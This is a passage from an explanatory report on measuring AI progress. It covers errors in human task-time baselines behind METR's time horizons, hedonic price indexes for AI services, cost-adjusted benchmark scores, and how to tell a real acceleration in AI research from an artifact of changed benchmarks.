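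An evaluator can use human time to combine two suites even if no model has run on both. Every task has a length in hours, so the evaluator can put the tasks from both suites into one regression and fit a single curve for each model. The human times link the suites, as overlap models do for ordinary benchmarks, so errors in those times become errors in the link.

Suppose the estimated lengths of the new tasks are 1.5 times too high. A model that completes half of all 18-hour tasks would then appear to have a horizon of 27 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, this would add about two and a half months to its apparent lead over older models. The error would affect strong models more because their horizons depend mostly on the new tasks. A weak model fails nearly all the long tasks, so the old suite largely determines its horizon. As models improve, the series would gradually move from the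 old suite's scale to the inflated one and show false progress.

Evaluators can check for this by running the same models on both suites and calculating a horizon from each. If several models have horizons of 8 hours on the old tasks and 12 on the new ones, either the human times are inconsistent or the new tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests. Evaluators would have to time people on some of the new tasks to tell which, and this is expensive because hiring two people for each of fifty 32-hour tasks means paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work.

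The update also includes more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that in one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Human time is a less helpful measure for such tasks because someone first has to decide what counts as success, and a model that never succeeds has no measurable horizon.

### How well people's times are measured

The formula treats the length of each task as a known number, but many lengths are rough. In version 1.1, 29 percent of tasks have no valid measured time, usually because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. These tasks use an expert's estimate instead. Long tasks have estimates more often than short ones, and the horizons of the newest models depend most on long tasks.

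METR compared the times of people who had completed the same task and found that 80 percent were within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, which it approximated by the geometric mean of those times. A task listed at 8 hours from one person's attempt could easily take a typical baseliner 4 hours or 16. With four successful attempts, the factor falls to about 1.6. For task lengths that were estimated rather than timed, the factor was about 4.

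This noise introduces a bias. The tasks with the longest listed times are likely to have overestimated times, just as the model at the top of a leaderboard is likely to have been lucky. If a task listed at 20 hours actually takes 8, a model that solves it gets too much credit.

METR estimated the size of this bias with a method called SIMEX. Because the existing noise can't be removed from the data, METR repeatedly added more, measured how much the horizons rose, and extended the trend backwards to zero noise. This correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36 percent. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the data, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 percent. A simpler adjustment, capping all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15 percent.

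Even when each person's time is measured perfectly, an evaluator has to decide how to combine several times into one. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary average is 5. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would increase its task lengths by about 25 percent overall.

Leaving out failed attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two engineers complete a task in 3 and 5 hours, and a third gives up after 10. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successes, which is 3.9 hours. Counting the failed attempt as 10 hours raises the mean to 5.3, and even this is probably too low, because the third engineer would have needed more than 10 hours to finish. METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. That is a reasonable argument for leaving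 out some of them, but not all.

ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, roughly as much as the SIMEX correction lowered them. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14 percent. The largest effect came from differences between people. If METR's baseliners were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals typically differ, all the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

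The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If everyone in the human sample takes twice as long as they should, every task length doubles and so does every horizon. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole line up without changing its slope.

The slope does change if the error depends on task length. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the listed times gradually become too high, reaching twice the true value for the longest tasks, the true range is 12.3 doublings, and the average doubling time should be about 8 percent longer. If the whole error instead builds up between 1 and 16 hours, the four measured doublings in that range are really three, and the recent doubling time should be a third longer. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most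 of the longer tasks have only estimated times.

ErnestScribbler points to another possible error of this kind. If METR assigned stronger baseliners to harder tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and correcting for this would make progress look faster. Testing this would require knowing which person attempted which task, which the available data did not show.

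A task's length in human hours also depends on who is timed. METR's baseliners start with no knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. A professional who already knows the code would usually be faster, as would a top engineer at an AI company. The same model would have a shorter horizon if it were measured against either of them.

### Equal ratios of time and equal steps in difficulty

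On METR's chart, the distance from 3 to 30 minutes is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the two increases don't require the same improvement from a model.

METR's formula assumes that a given ratio of human time always has the same effect on a model's odds of success. With a slope of 0.6, for example, making a task ten times longer divides the odds by four, whether it was short or long to begin with. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relation with a flexible curve f, shared by all the AI systems:

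logit(p) = a − b × f(log t)

Here a is the system's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The data determine the shape of f, which may rise steeply in some places and stay almost flat in others. A second version of the model also lets individual tasks be easier or harder than others of the same length. The researchers fitted both versions to 26 AI systems and tested the predictions on groups of tasks left out of the fit.

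The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A typical 20-minute task in METR's suite was hardly more difficult for an AI system than a typical 3-minute one. A small gain in ability could therefore extend a model's horizon across most of that range, while a tenfold increase above 30 minutes required a much larger one. Both versions predicted the left-out results better than the straight line on all twelve measures, though for most individual systems the improvement was within the margin of error.

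The flat stretch mainly affects models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from around the time of GPT-4. For some of these, the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95 percent confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the finding doesn't directly undermine METR's recent horizons. But it makes the historical chart harder to interpret, because some increases in horizon were much easier to achieve than others that look the same size on the chart.

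The researchers also plotted the ability values a without converting them to human time. Once stretched and shifted, these values matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the researchers' own corrected time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability on the suite even where its labels in minutes are wrong. If so, the steady rise on the chart still reflects a real rise in ability, but there is less support for the claim that a particular model can handle tasks of a particular length.

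The relation may not stay straight for tasks longer than those in version 1.1. If tasks of 30 and 100 hours turned out to be about equally hard for AI, horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement. If difficulty rose steeply instead, horizons could stall while models kept improving. Evaluators can check for either pattern by estimating each new task's difficulty from the models' results and plotting it against human time.

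The relation between human time and AI success also varies by kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its visual interface, partly because the models' vision was poor. On video-understanding tasks, human time was a poor predictor of which tasks the models would solve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems, warns that its horizons depend on the human baseline, the family of tasks and the available attempts. Adding tasks from a new field may therefore change the trend even if every human time is correct.

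### People who work with AI

Human working time is independent of AI models only if the people being timed work without them. A programmer with a coding agent may finish in two hours a task that used to take eight. If METR timed programmers with agents on its new tasks but kept the old times for existing ones, equally difficult tasks would get different lengths depending on when METR timed them.

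METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with the newer Claude Fable 5. METR randomly assigned each participant one of the two models and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

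If the people who set the baseline made the same switch, an eight-hour task would become a 4.4-hour task, and the horizon of an unchanged model would fall by 45 percent. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would hide almost four months of progress. If this happened with each new generation of assistants, AI progress could look much slower than it is, because the people setting the baseline would get faster as the models improved. However, the figure of 1.8 comes from one optimisation task, and other work may benefit more or less.

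Measuring how long people take without AI is also getting harder. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and found that the tools of early 2025 slowed them down. A follow-up suggested that newer models made developers considerably faster, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial now unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. AI probably helped less with the remaining tasks, so the true speed-up was likely larger than the raw data suggested.

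Reluctance to work without AI could also affect human baselines. If most good programmers refuse to spend 30 hours on a task without AI, the people who accept may be unusually slow, unusually well paid or out of practice with modern tools. Their times would still measure unaided work, but by a different kind of people than before.

Many developers also run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time for each task ambiguous. Suppose a developer supervises four agents for four hours, and each agent completes one task. Each task took four hours from start to finish, but on average only one hour of the developer's attention. A horizon based on elapsed time would be four times as long as one based on attention. METR has begun to explore other approaches, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents keep.

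If an engineer took six hours to complete a task in 2024 without AI, six hours is still a valid length for that task in 2026, provided that the task and its software environment haven't changed. The difficulty arises when evaluators add tasks, because the people timed on them may have different tools. Evaluators should therefore record when each time was measured and which tools the person could use.

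Evaluators can also link the new human baseline to the old one by giving the new baseliners some of the old tasks. If they take two thirds as long as the original baseliners did, multiplying their times on new tasks by 1.5 converts those times to the old scale. Like any ratio link, this assumes that the factor is the same for every task. AI assistance may save most of the time on a routine programming job and very little on a long research problem, so the old tasks in the sample should resemble the new ones in kind and, as far as possible, in length.

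## Adjusting prices and scores for quality

Scores, ratings and time horizons all leave out what a model costs to run. A new model may score higher partly because ten times as much money is spent on each answer. Prices, in turn, leave out quality. If models improve while the average price of AI services stays the same, customers get more for their money, but the average price doesn't reflect this. Hedonic regression estimates how price depends on quality, then uses the result to separate price changes due to quality from other price changes. The same method can adjust scores for cost by estimating how scores depend on it.

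### The time-dummy hedonic regression

An analyst collects the prices of many models over several months, along with a measure of each model's capability, and fits the equation

ln p = α + β × capability + δₜ + error

where p is a model's price in month t and α is a constant. The coefficient β describes how much more customers pay for a more capable model in the same month. The month effect δₜ is the same for every model on sale in month t, and it captures the price change that capability doesn't explain. The price index at constant capability is therefore e^(δₜ − δ₀). The name comes from the dummy variables that represent the months, each of which is 1 for prices from its own month and 0 for all others.

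The time-product-dummy regression estimates a separate effect for each product, so a product doesn't influence the index until its second month. Here, capability replaces the product effects. A new model influences the index from its first month, because its capability can be used to estimate what it would have cost a month earlier.

The regression chooses the month effects so that the errors average zero within each month. Averaging the equation over all the models on sale in month t therefore gives

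mean ln p = α + β × mean capability + δₜ

Subtracting the same equation for the previous month leaves

δₜ − δₜ₋₁ = change in mean ln p − β × change in mean capability

Suppose the mean log price rises by 0.05, or about 5 percent, while mean capability rises by 0.8 standard deviations. If β is 0.6, the month effect changes by 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.43. Since e^−0.43 is 0.65, the price at constant capability has fallen by 35 percent, even though the average model has become more expensive. If β is 0.3, the month effect changes by −0.19 and the price at constant capability falls by 17 percent.

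A β of 0.6 means that a model one standard deviation more capable than another costs 82 percent more in the same month, and a β of 0.3 means that it costs 35 percent more. The more customers have to pay for extra capability, the more an improvement at an unchanged price is worth to them. If all models cost the same, β would be zero and improvements in capability would not affect the index.

### Why matched models missed the fall in chip prices

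Microprocessors show what can go wrong without this adjustment. The US Producer Price Index, which tracks the prices producers receive, showed microprocessor prices falling by 6 percent a year between 2009 and 2013. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) used a hedonic index and estimated a fall of 42 percent a year. After four years, performance that had cost $100 would cost $78 according to the official index and $11 according to the hedonic one.

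The official index follows matched models. This works if producers cut the prices of old chips when better ones arrive, as Intel used to do. Every desktop chip that Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about 20 percent of those introduced from 2010 to 2012 did.

Suppose an old chip always costs $200, and a new one that is twice as fast enters at $200 and stays at that price. A matched-model index leaves the new chip out in the month it arrives because it has no earlier price. The index includes the chip in later months, but its price doesn't change in those months. The index therefore never shows that buyers can now get twice the speed for the same money.

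Nobody outside Intel knows why its list prices stopped falling. Intel may have given large customers unpublished discounts on older chips, or it may have kept the prices high and accepted lower sales. Either way, the list price of an old chip is a poor guide to what most buyers were paying. Byrne and colleagues therefore used only the first four quarterly prices of each chip in their preferred index.

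Their choice of quality measure mattered too. When they used technical characteristics such as clock speed instead of performance tests, the measured decline in prices slowed sharply after 2004, much as it did in the official index. Clock speeds had stopped rising because the chips were overheating, but Intel kept improving performance in other ways, and test scores rose by 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. An AI price index that measured quality by the number of parameters could miss improvements in the same way.

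The performance tests changed in 2006, but the researchers did not have to convert scores between versions because each regression covered two adjacent years and used only one version. The regression for 2006 and 2007 was the first to use the new version. The researchers then chained the price changes from the regressions. Scores in a hedonic index need to be comparable only within each regression, so a series can continue after a benchmark changes as long as there are enough scores on both versions around the changeover.

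### A price index for AI services

List prices of AI models behave like Intel's later list prices. Zhang and colleagues found that prices on OpenRouter changed in only 3.5 percent of weekly observations, and that the prices of heavily used models were as likely to rise as to fall.

Zhu built a hedonic index for this market from 21,024 monthly list prices, which cover 3,208 models from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. Most of the prices come from archived web pages. Each price is for a million tokens, with three input tokens for every output token. The regression uses only the 500 models that have both a price and a capability estimate.

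The capability scale comes from a form of item response theory model fitted to 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Zhu first fitted ten anchor benchmarks, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. To qualify as an anchor, a benchmark needed at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and ten from later ones, and had to still distinguish between the later models. Fixing the anchors prevents a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the scale, but any fault in the anchors affects all the other estimates.

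Zhu fitted the price regression in 13-month windows and spliced the newest monthly change from each onto the series. The windows allow β to change, and it roughly halved over the period. The main results cover January 2025 to July 2026:

- The matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7 percent.
- The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year, or 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.89.
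- The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year.

The entire hedonic decline therefore came from better models. Mean capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations in 18 months, and the new models cost about as much as the ones they surpassed.

The decline was uneven, and an annual rate calculated from a few large drops is a poor basis for a forecast. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025. When Zhu left out the models released around September, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, September's drop disappeared. In the first seven months of 2026, the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.28.

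The index also counts every listing equally, regardless of how much it is used. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, weighting by token usage raised the estimated annual fall from 1.94 to 3.07 in logs. This estimate used a small sample and a simpler regression, so it suggests that the unweighted index may understate the fall, but it doesn't establish by how much.

### Uncertainty about capability

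Capability is itself an estimate, and the size of the price decline depends on how the analyst handles the error in it. Zhu compared three treatments:

- Point estimates: treat each capability estimate as exact. The index then falls by 0.89 a year.
- Regression calibration: move each estimate towards the average for models that first appeared in the same month, with the least certain estimates moving furthest. This gives 0.75.
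- Plausible values: draw 20 possible capabilities for each model from the range that fits its scores, calculate the index with each set and combine the results. This gives the main estimate of 0.51.

Before estimating the index, Zhu had chosen to use plausible values, which are random draws of capability. This method has a known bias here because the draws are made without using prices. They add noise unrelated to price, which weakens β, the estimated relation between capability and price. In a typical window, β was only 61 percent of its value with point estimates. Point estimates, however, leave out the uncertainty in capability. Zhu does not claim to know which method is correct, so the differences between them are part of the uncertainty about the result.

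### A price fall caused by a change of source

The first version of Zhu's paper reported a much faster decline of 0.73 a year, over a period ending in August 2026. August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The two rates imply that the index fell by about 32 percent in August alone, more than in any earlier month.

The two sources listed different models and labelled them differently. Only 9 of the 295 endpoints in the July data appeared again in August. Zhu still found 203 models with a price in both months, and their median price change was zero. The apparent price collapse came from the change of source, so the November version of the paper ends the main series in July.

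Zhu had set a rule in advance for deciding whether to keep August, based on how much of the fall came from older models appearing in the data for the first time. August passed, with only 12 percent, but the rule didn't help when nearly all the listings had changed, so Zhu left August out of the main result. Zhu made this change after seeing the results, but it weakened the main finding rather than making it more striking. Zhu reports the August result separately so readers can see how much difference it makes.

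Comparing the prices of models that appear in both sources would have revealed the problem immediately. The same check detects when a capability index has been re-based.

### An audit of the anchor benchmarks

Zhu also tested whether the anchor benchmarks measure the same thing for old and new models. A test shows differential functioning if test-takers of equal ability do better or worse on it depending on their group. For example, a 2023 model and a 2025 model that are equally capable according to all the other benchmarks should score about the same on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. If the 2025 models consistently do better than their general capability predicts, the test has become easier for newer models.

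The check adds one term to the formula for a score:

logit(score) = slope × (capability − difficulty − γ × group) + error

where the group is 0 for one set of models and 1 for the other. If γ differs clearly from zero, the benchmark functions differently for the two groups. Scores also bunch together near 100 percent, which could produce a false difference between weak and strong groups. Zhu therefore allowed for a curved relation between capability and score before testing γ.

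The original plan was to compare models released before and after each benchmark's publication, since only the later ones could have trained on it. But seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly all the models, which left too few earlier models to compare. A second test grouped models by release year and could examine nine anchors. Six of them functioned differently across years: MMLU, WinoGrande, GSM8K, HellaSwag, GPQA Diamond and ARC (AI2's science questions).

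Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could real changes in what models are good at. If developers began training models more on mathematics, newer models would do unusually well on GSM8K without having seen its questions. Developers also reported 40 percent of the anchor scores themselves, compared with 19 percent for the other benchmarks, and they may have chosen favourable settings.

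The remaining four anchors may not be sound. In Zhu's appendix, the before-and-after test flagged all three anchors it could examine: WeirdML, the mock AIME mathematics exam and METR's time-horizon tasks. Only MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, was flagged by neither test. The two tests give different results for WeirdML and the mock exam, so they don't establish which anchors are trustworthy.

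Zhu then estimated the scale again without the six anchors that had failed the calendar-year test. For the 496 models that could be compared, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998. The price index changed much more:

| Treatment of error | Annual fall, all anchors | Annual fall, six excluded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
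| Point estimates | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The full range is therefore 0.34 to 0.89 a year, or 29 to 59 percent. The difference for plausible values is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two differences are not. Without the six anchors, the hedonic index still falls about five times as fast as the matched-model index, but only the interval for point estimates excludes zero.

### Why rankings do not fix distances

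Excluding the anchors hardly changed the models' average improvement, which rose from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations with point estimates. But β fell from a median of 1.00 to 0.48, because the new scale put models with different prices further apart in capability, relative to the overall spread. Each step in capability therefore corresponded to a smaller difference in price.

A small example shows how this can happen without any model changing its rank. A and B are on sale in the first month, and C and D replace them in the second:

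| Model | Month | Price | Capability, scale 1 | Capability, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | $2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | $1 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 2 | $2 | 3 | 9 |

On scale 1, paying twice as much buys one more point of capability in either month. Mean capability rises by two points between the months, a gain that would otherwise require paying four times as much. Since the average price hasn't changed, the price at constant capability has fallen by 75 percent.

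On scale 2, doubling the price buys four more points, and mean capability rises by five points. The improvement is worth only 1.25 doublings in price, and the price at constant capability falls by 58 percent. The two scales have a rank correlation of exactly 1 but imply different price declines.

Multiplying a whole scale by ten would not change the result, because β would become a tenth as large. The result depends on the improvement over time relative to the capability gap between cheap and expensive models. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others changes that ratio but leaves the ranking of models the same, so the 0.93 rank correlation between Zhu's scale and the Epoch Capabilities Index is weak evidence that the distances on Zhu's scale are right.

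### What other estimates hold constant

Other estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from a few percent to several hundredfold a year. They mostly measure different things, because each holds a different factor constant.

The OECD adjusts prices for quality using the characteristics of models and their providers. Zhu reports that the OECD's price index fell by about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58 percent a year. This is close to the fastest decline Zhu estimates, but the OECD's index also covers services other than text and code, and its period ends when Zhu's begins.

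Zhang and colleagues hold more characteristics constant. Their regression includes capability, speed, the amount of text a model can take in, whether it is a reasoning model and whether its weights are open. They weight models by the tokens sold on OpenRouter and find that quality-adjusted prices fell 71 percent a year from February 2024 to October 2026. The weighting by tokens, the additional characteristics and the longer period may all contribute to the difference from Zhu's 40 percent.

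The matched-model index fell by 14 percent a year without weights but rose by 11 percent with them. Two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had started at promotional prices that later went up. The average price customers paid per token fell by 17 percent a year as they moved to cheaper models. These figures don't contradict the 71 percent figure, because only that one holds capability constant across different models.

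Threshold studies use a simpler method, tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score. In 2025, Epoch AI found that this price per token fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

A price per token can be misleading, because newer models often write much longer answers. If a model costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, each answer costs twice as much. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the cost of running a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. This estimate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. The decline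 was slower across all models.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. The estimate uses the cheapest way to reach each score, including the choice of reasoning setting and token budget. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question in January 2025. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004 a question, a fall of roughly 725-fold, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). This example is far from typical, since at a factor of 13 a year the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

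| Estimate | What it holds constant | Period | Annual factor of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | The same model from the same provider | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic | Estimated capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 (range 1.4 to 2.4) |
| OECD | Model and provider characteristics | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, matched models, unweighted | The same model version | February 2024 to October 2026 | 1.2 |
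| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | Capability and four other characteristics | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, price per token | Benchmark score | Three years to 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of a benchmark run | Benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman, cost per question | Benchmark score | Since 2023 | 13 |

Threshold studies track the cheapest suitable model, while a hedonic index averages over all models on sale, including ones that few people should buy. This difference does not fully explain the gap between their results, because even the lowest prices fell slowly in Zhu's data. Among models above the January 2025 median for capability, the lowest price per token fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year, and among those above the 75th percentile, it fell by a factor of 2.3.

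The choice of threshold probably matters more. When a score is new, often only one expensive model can reach it, and cheaper competitors soon follow. The price of reaching a score has less room to fall once many models can reach it. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond but only 1.7 for the lowest. A study that mostly picks scores near the frontier will therefore find faster declines than one that covers the whole market.

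Token use is another reason the estimates differ. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, but had token counts only from July or August 2026 and had to apply them to all earlier months. The resulting estimates range from a fall of 0.48 a year to a rise of 0.79, and every interval includes zero. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's data, so they cannot be used to confirm or contradict the factor of 13.

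Another option is to measure the cost per correct answer. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) does this by dividing the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 15 cents per attempt and succeeds 90 percent of the time costs about 17 cents. For difficult mathematics, the lowest cost per correct answer halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. The measure assumes that checking an answer is free, which is reasonable for software with good tests but not for legal advice.

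Sorting models by price doesn't hold quality constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve every 1.1 years among economy models, but it defines these as models that cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens. A price change alone can move a model into or out of the group.

### Comparing scores at the same cost

The reverse regression puts the score on the left and asks how much models improve if the cost stays the same:

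logit(score) = a + b × time + c × log(cost) + error

If newer models score higher mainly because they cost more to run, b will shrink when the analyst adds cost to the equation. Gundlach and colleagues tried this on models that offered the best score for their cost:

| Benchmark | Observations | Logits gained per year | Logits gained per year at constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
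| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Mock AIME exam | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |

On GPQA Diamond, about half the measured progress is associated with higher spending. If a model scores 50 percent, its successor a year later would score 79 percent on the unadjusted trend, but 66 percent if the cost stayed the same. On the other two benchmarks, spending accounts for less than a fifth of the trend.

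These results don't hold for every selection of models. Among the seven observations that set records on GPQA Diamond, the trend is 1.00 logits a year with or without the adjustment. Among the five that set records on the mock AIME exam, the adjustment raises the trend from 2.5 to 3.3 logits a year. With so few observations, the regression can't reliably separate the effect of cost from the effect of time.

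Even with more data, the estimated fall in cost depends on whether score is regressed on cost or cost on score. The published coefficients are consistent with each other if cost is in base-10 logarithms, so a tenfold increase in cost on GPQA Diamond goes with a score 0.57 logits higher. Solving that equation for cost at a constant score gives an annual fall by a factor of 10^(0.68/0.57), or about 16. Regressing cost on score with the same 53 observations gives a factor of only 5.3. Each regression treats all the scatter as error in its dependent variable. If both cost and score are imperfect measures, the true factor probably lies between the two estimates.

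The coefficient can also adjust two models' scores to the same cost. Suppose one model scores 80 percent on GPQA Diamond for $10 and another scores 75 percent for $1. Subtracting 0.57 logits from the first model's score gives 69 percent at $1, which is below the second model's 75 percent. This adjustment is only rough, because the coefficient comes from comparing different models. Expensive models are often larger and also produce longer outputs, so the regression doesn't show how a particular model would perform if it had to stop reasoning sooner.

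### Effort settings and harnesses

Running each model at several settings gives better evidence. An evaluator can then fit

logit(score) = model effect + c × log(token budget) + effort effect + harness effect + error

and use it to predict every model's score with the same budget, effort and harness. If the effort setting works mainly by changing the number of tokens a model uses, the equation should include the setting or the tokens actually used, but not both. Otherwise, the two effects are hard to separate.

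Higher effort settings help some models more than others. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, the spread between effort settings averages 24 points across Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A regression that assumed this average for all three would add 5 points too few for Sonnet and 4 too many for Sol. Errors of that size could easily reverse a ranking, so the regression needs a separate effort effect for each model, or at least for each family. Settings with the same name may also mean different things at different companies, so tokens or dollars are a better basis for comparison.

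Estimating harness effects requires models that have run in more than one harness. Suppose model A scores 60 percent in harness 1 and 70 percent in harness 2, while model B has run only in harness 2 and scores 72 percent. Harness 2 adds 0.44 logits to A's score. If it helps B equally, B would score 62 percent in harness 1, so B's lead is about 2 points. Comparing B's 72 percent with A's 60 percent would give a lead of 12 points. If each company tests its models only in its own harness, a regression cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

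Even a small change to a harness can affect a close comparison. For example, Claude Code's instruction to write shorter answers caused a 3 percent drop. The differences between effort settings are much larger.

### Is effort part of the product?

Adjusting for effort can hide real progress. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, lets models make productive use of longer outputs. The newer model can then solve some tasks that the earlier model could not have solved with any amount of computation when answering. If an evaluator limits both models to the same short outputs, the comparison excludes much of what the newer model has learned.

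Spending more on an old model is also a poor substitute for a better one. Erol and colleagues tested two common ways to do this: majority voting (taking the most frequent of several answers) and self-refinement (having a model revise its own work). Neither usually improved accuracy enough to justify its cost. This supports the view that the ability to benefit from a larger budget is itself a capability.

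But customers have to pay for the tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best-performing model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. A company with a fixed budget may get much less from a new model than its top score suggests. Performance at maximum effort matters more to someone worried about the most dangerous thing a model could do, because a determined attacker or a wealthy government may not mind the cost.

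Evaluators can run each model at several budgets and publish its score at each one, rather than choose a single standard. Suppose model A scores 60 percent at $1 and 65 percent at $10, while model B scores 50 percent at $1 and 80 percent at $10. A is the better choice at $1, and B is better at $10. A regression that assumes extra spending helps both models equally would have to put the same model ahead at every budget.

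## Separating a real acceleration from a change of instrument

If AI systems are speeding up AI research, capability measurements should start to rise faster. Safety researchers watch for this because the resulting better models could speed up research further. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold at research automation that dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace.

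METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

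*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The estimates are so close to 2 that an error of a few tenths could change the conclusion about whether Anthropic has crossed it.

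### How more frequent links imitate an acceleration

Suppose models improve by 1.0 logits a year and every link between benchmark versions adds a false gain of 0.1 logits. With one link a year, measured growth is 1.1 logits a year. If evaluators start revising the benchmark four times a year, measured growth rises to 1.4. Progress appears to have sped up by 27 percent, although the models are still improving at the same rate.

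A bias of this size can double measured growth only if revisions become monthly, which would bring growth to 2.2. A bias of 0.5 per link would double measured growth from 1.5 with one link a year to 3.0 with four. A bias that large is conceivable in a badly filtered series, since filtering questions against the link model produced a false gain of 0.54 logits in the earlier example.

The bias can also hide an acceleration. If each link lowers measured growth by 0.1, and true growth rises from 1.0 to 1.3 while the number of links rises from one to four, measured growth is 0.9 in both periods.

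Faster progress saturates benchmarks sooner and so leads to more revisions, as happened with the Artificial Analysis index. A real acceleration can therefore start at the same time as a false one, so counting the links isn't enough to tell them apart.

A single revision to a test can make progress appear to accelerate. METR's estimated trend became 26 percent faster when METR moved to version 1.1 of its task suite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar effect from a change of hardware, in a test where a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. The results depended on the processor each run happened to get, so Anthropic repeated the test for older models on a fixed processor. Claude Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from 42.4-fold to 60.8-fold, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's result rose by 59 percent. Claude Mythos 5 achieved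 69.6-fold on the fixed processor, which is 64 percent more than Mythos Preview's old result but only 14 percent more than its new one.

### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for an acceleration:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, using version 1.1 of the suite
- an index of mathematics, fitted question by question to several benchmarks
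- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code

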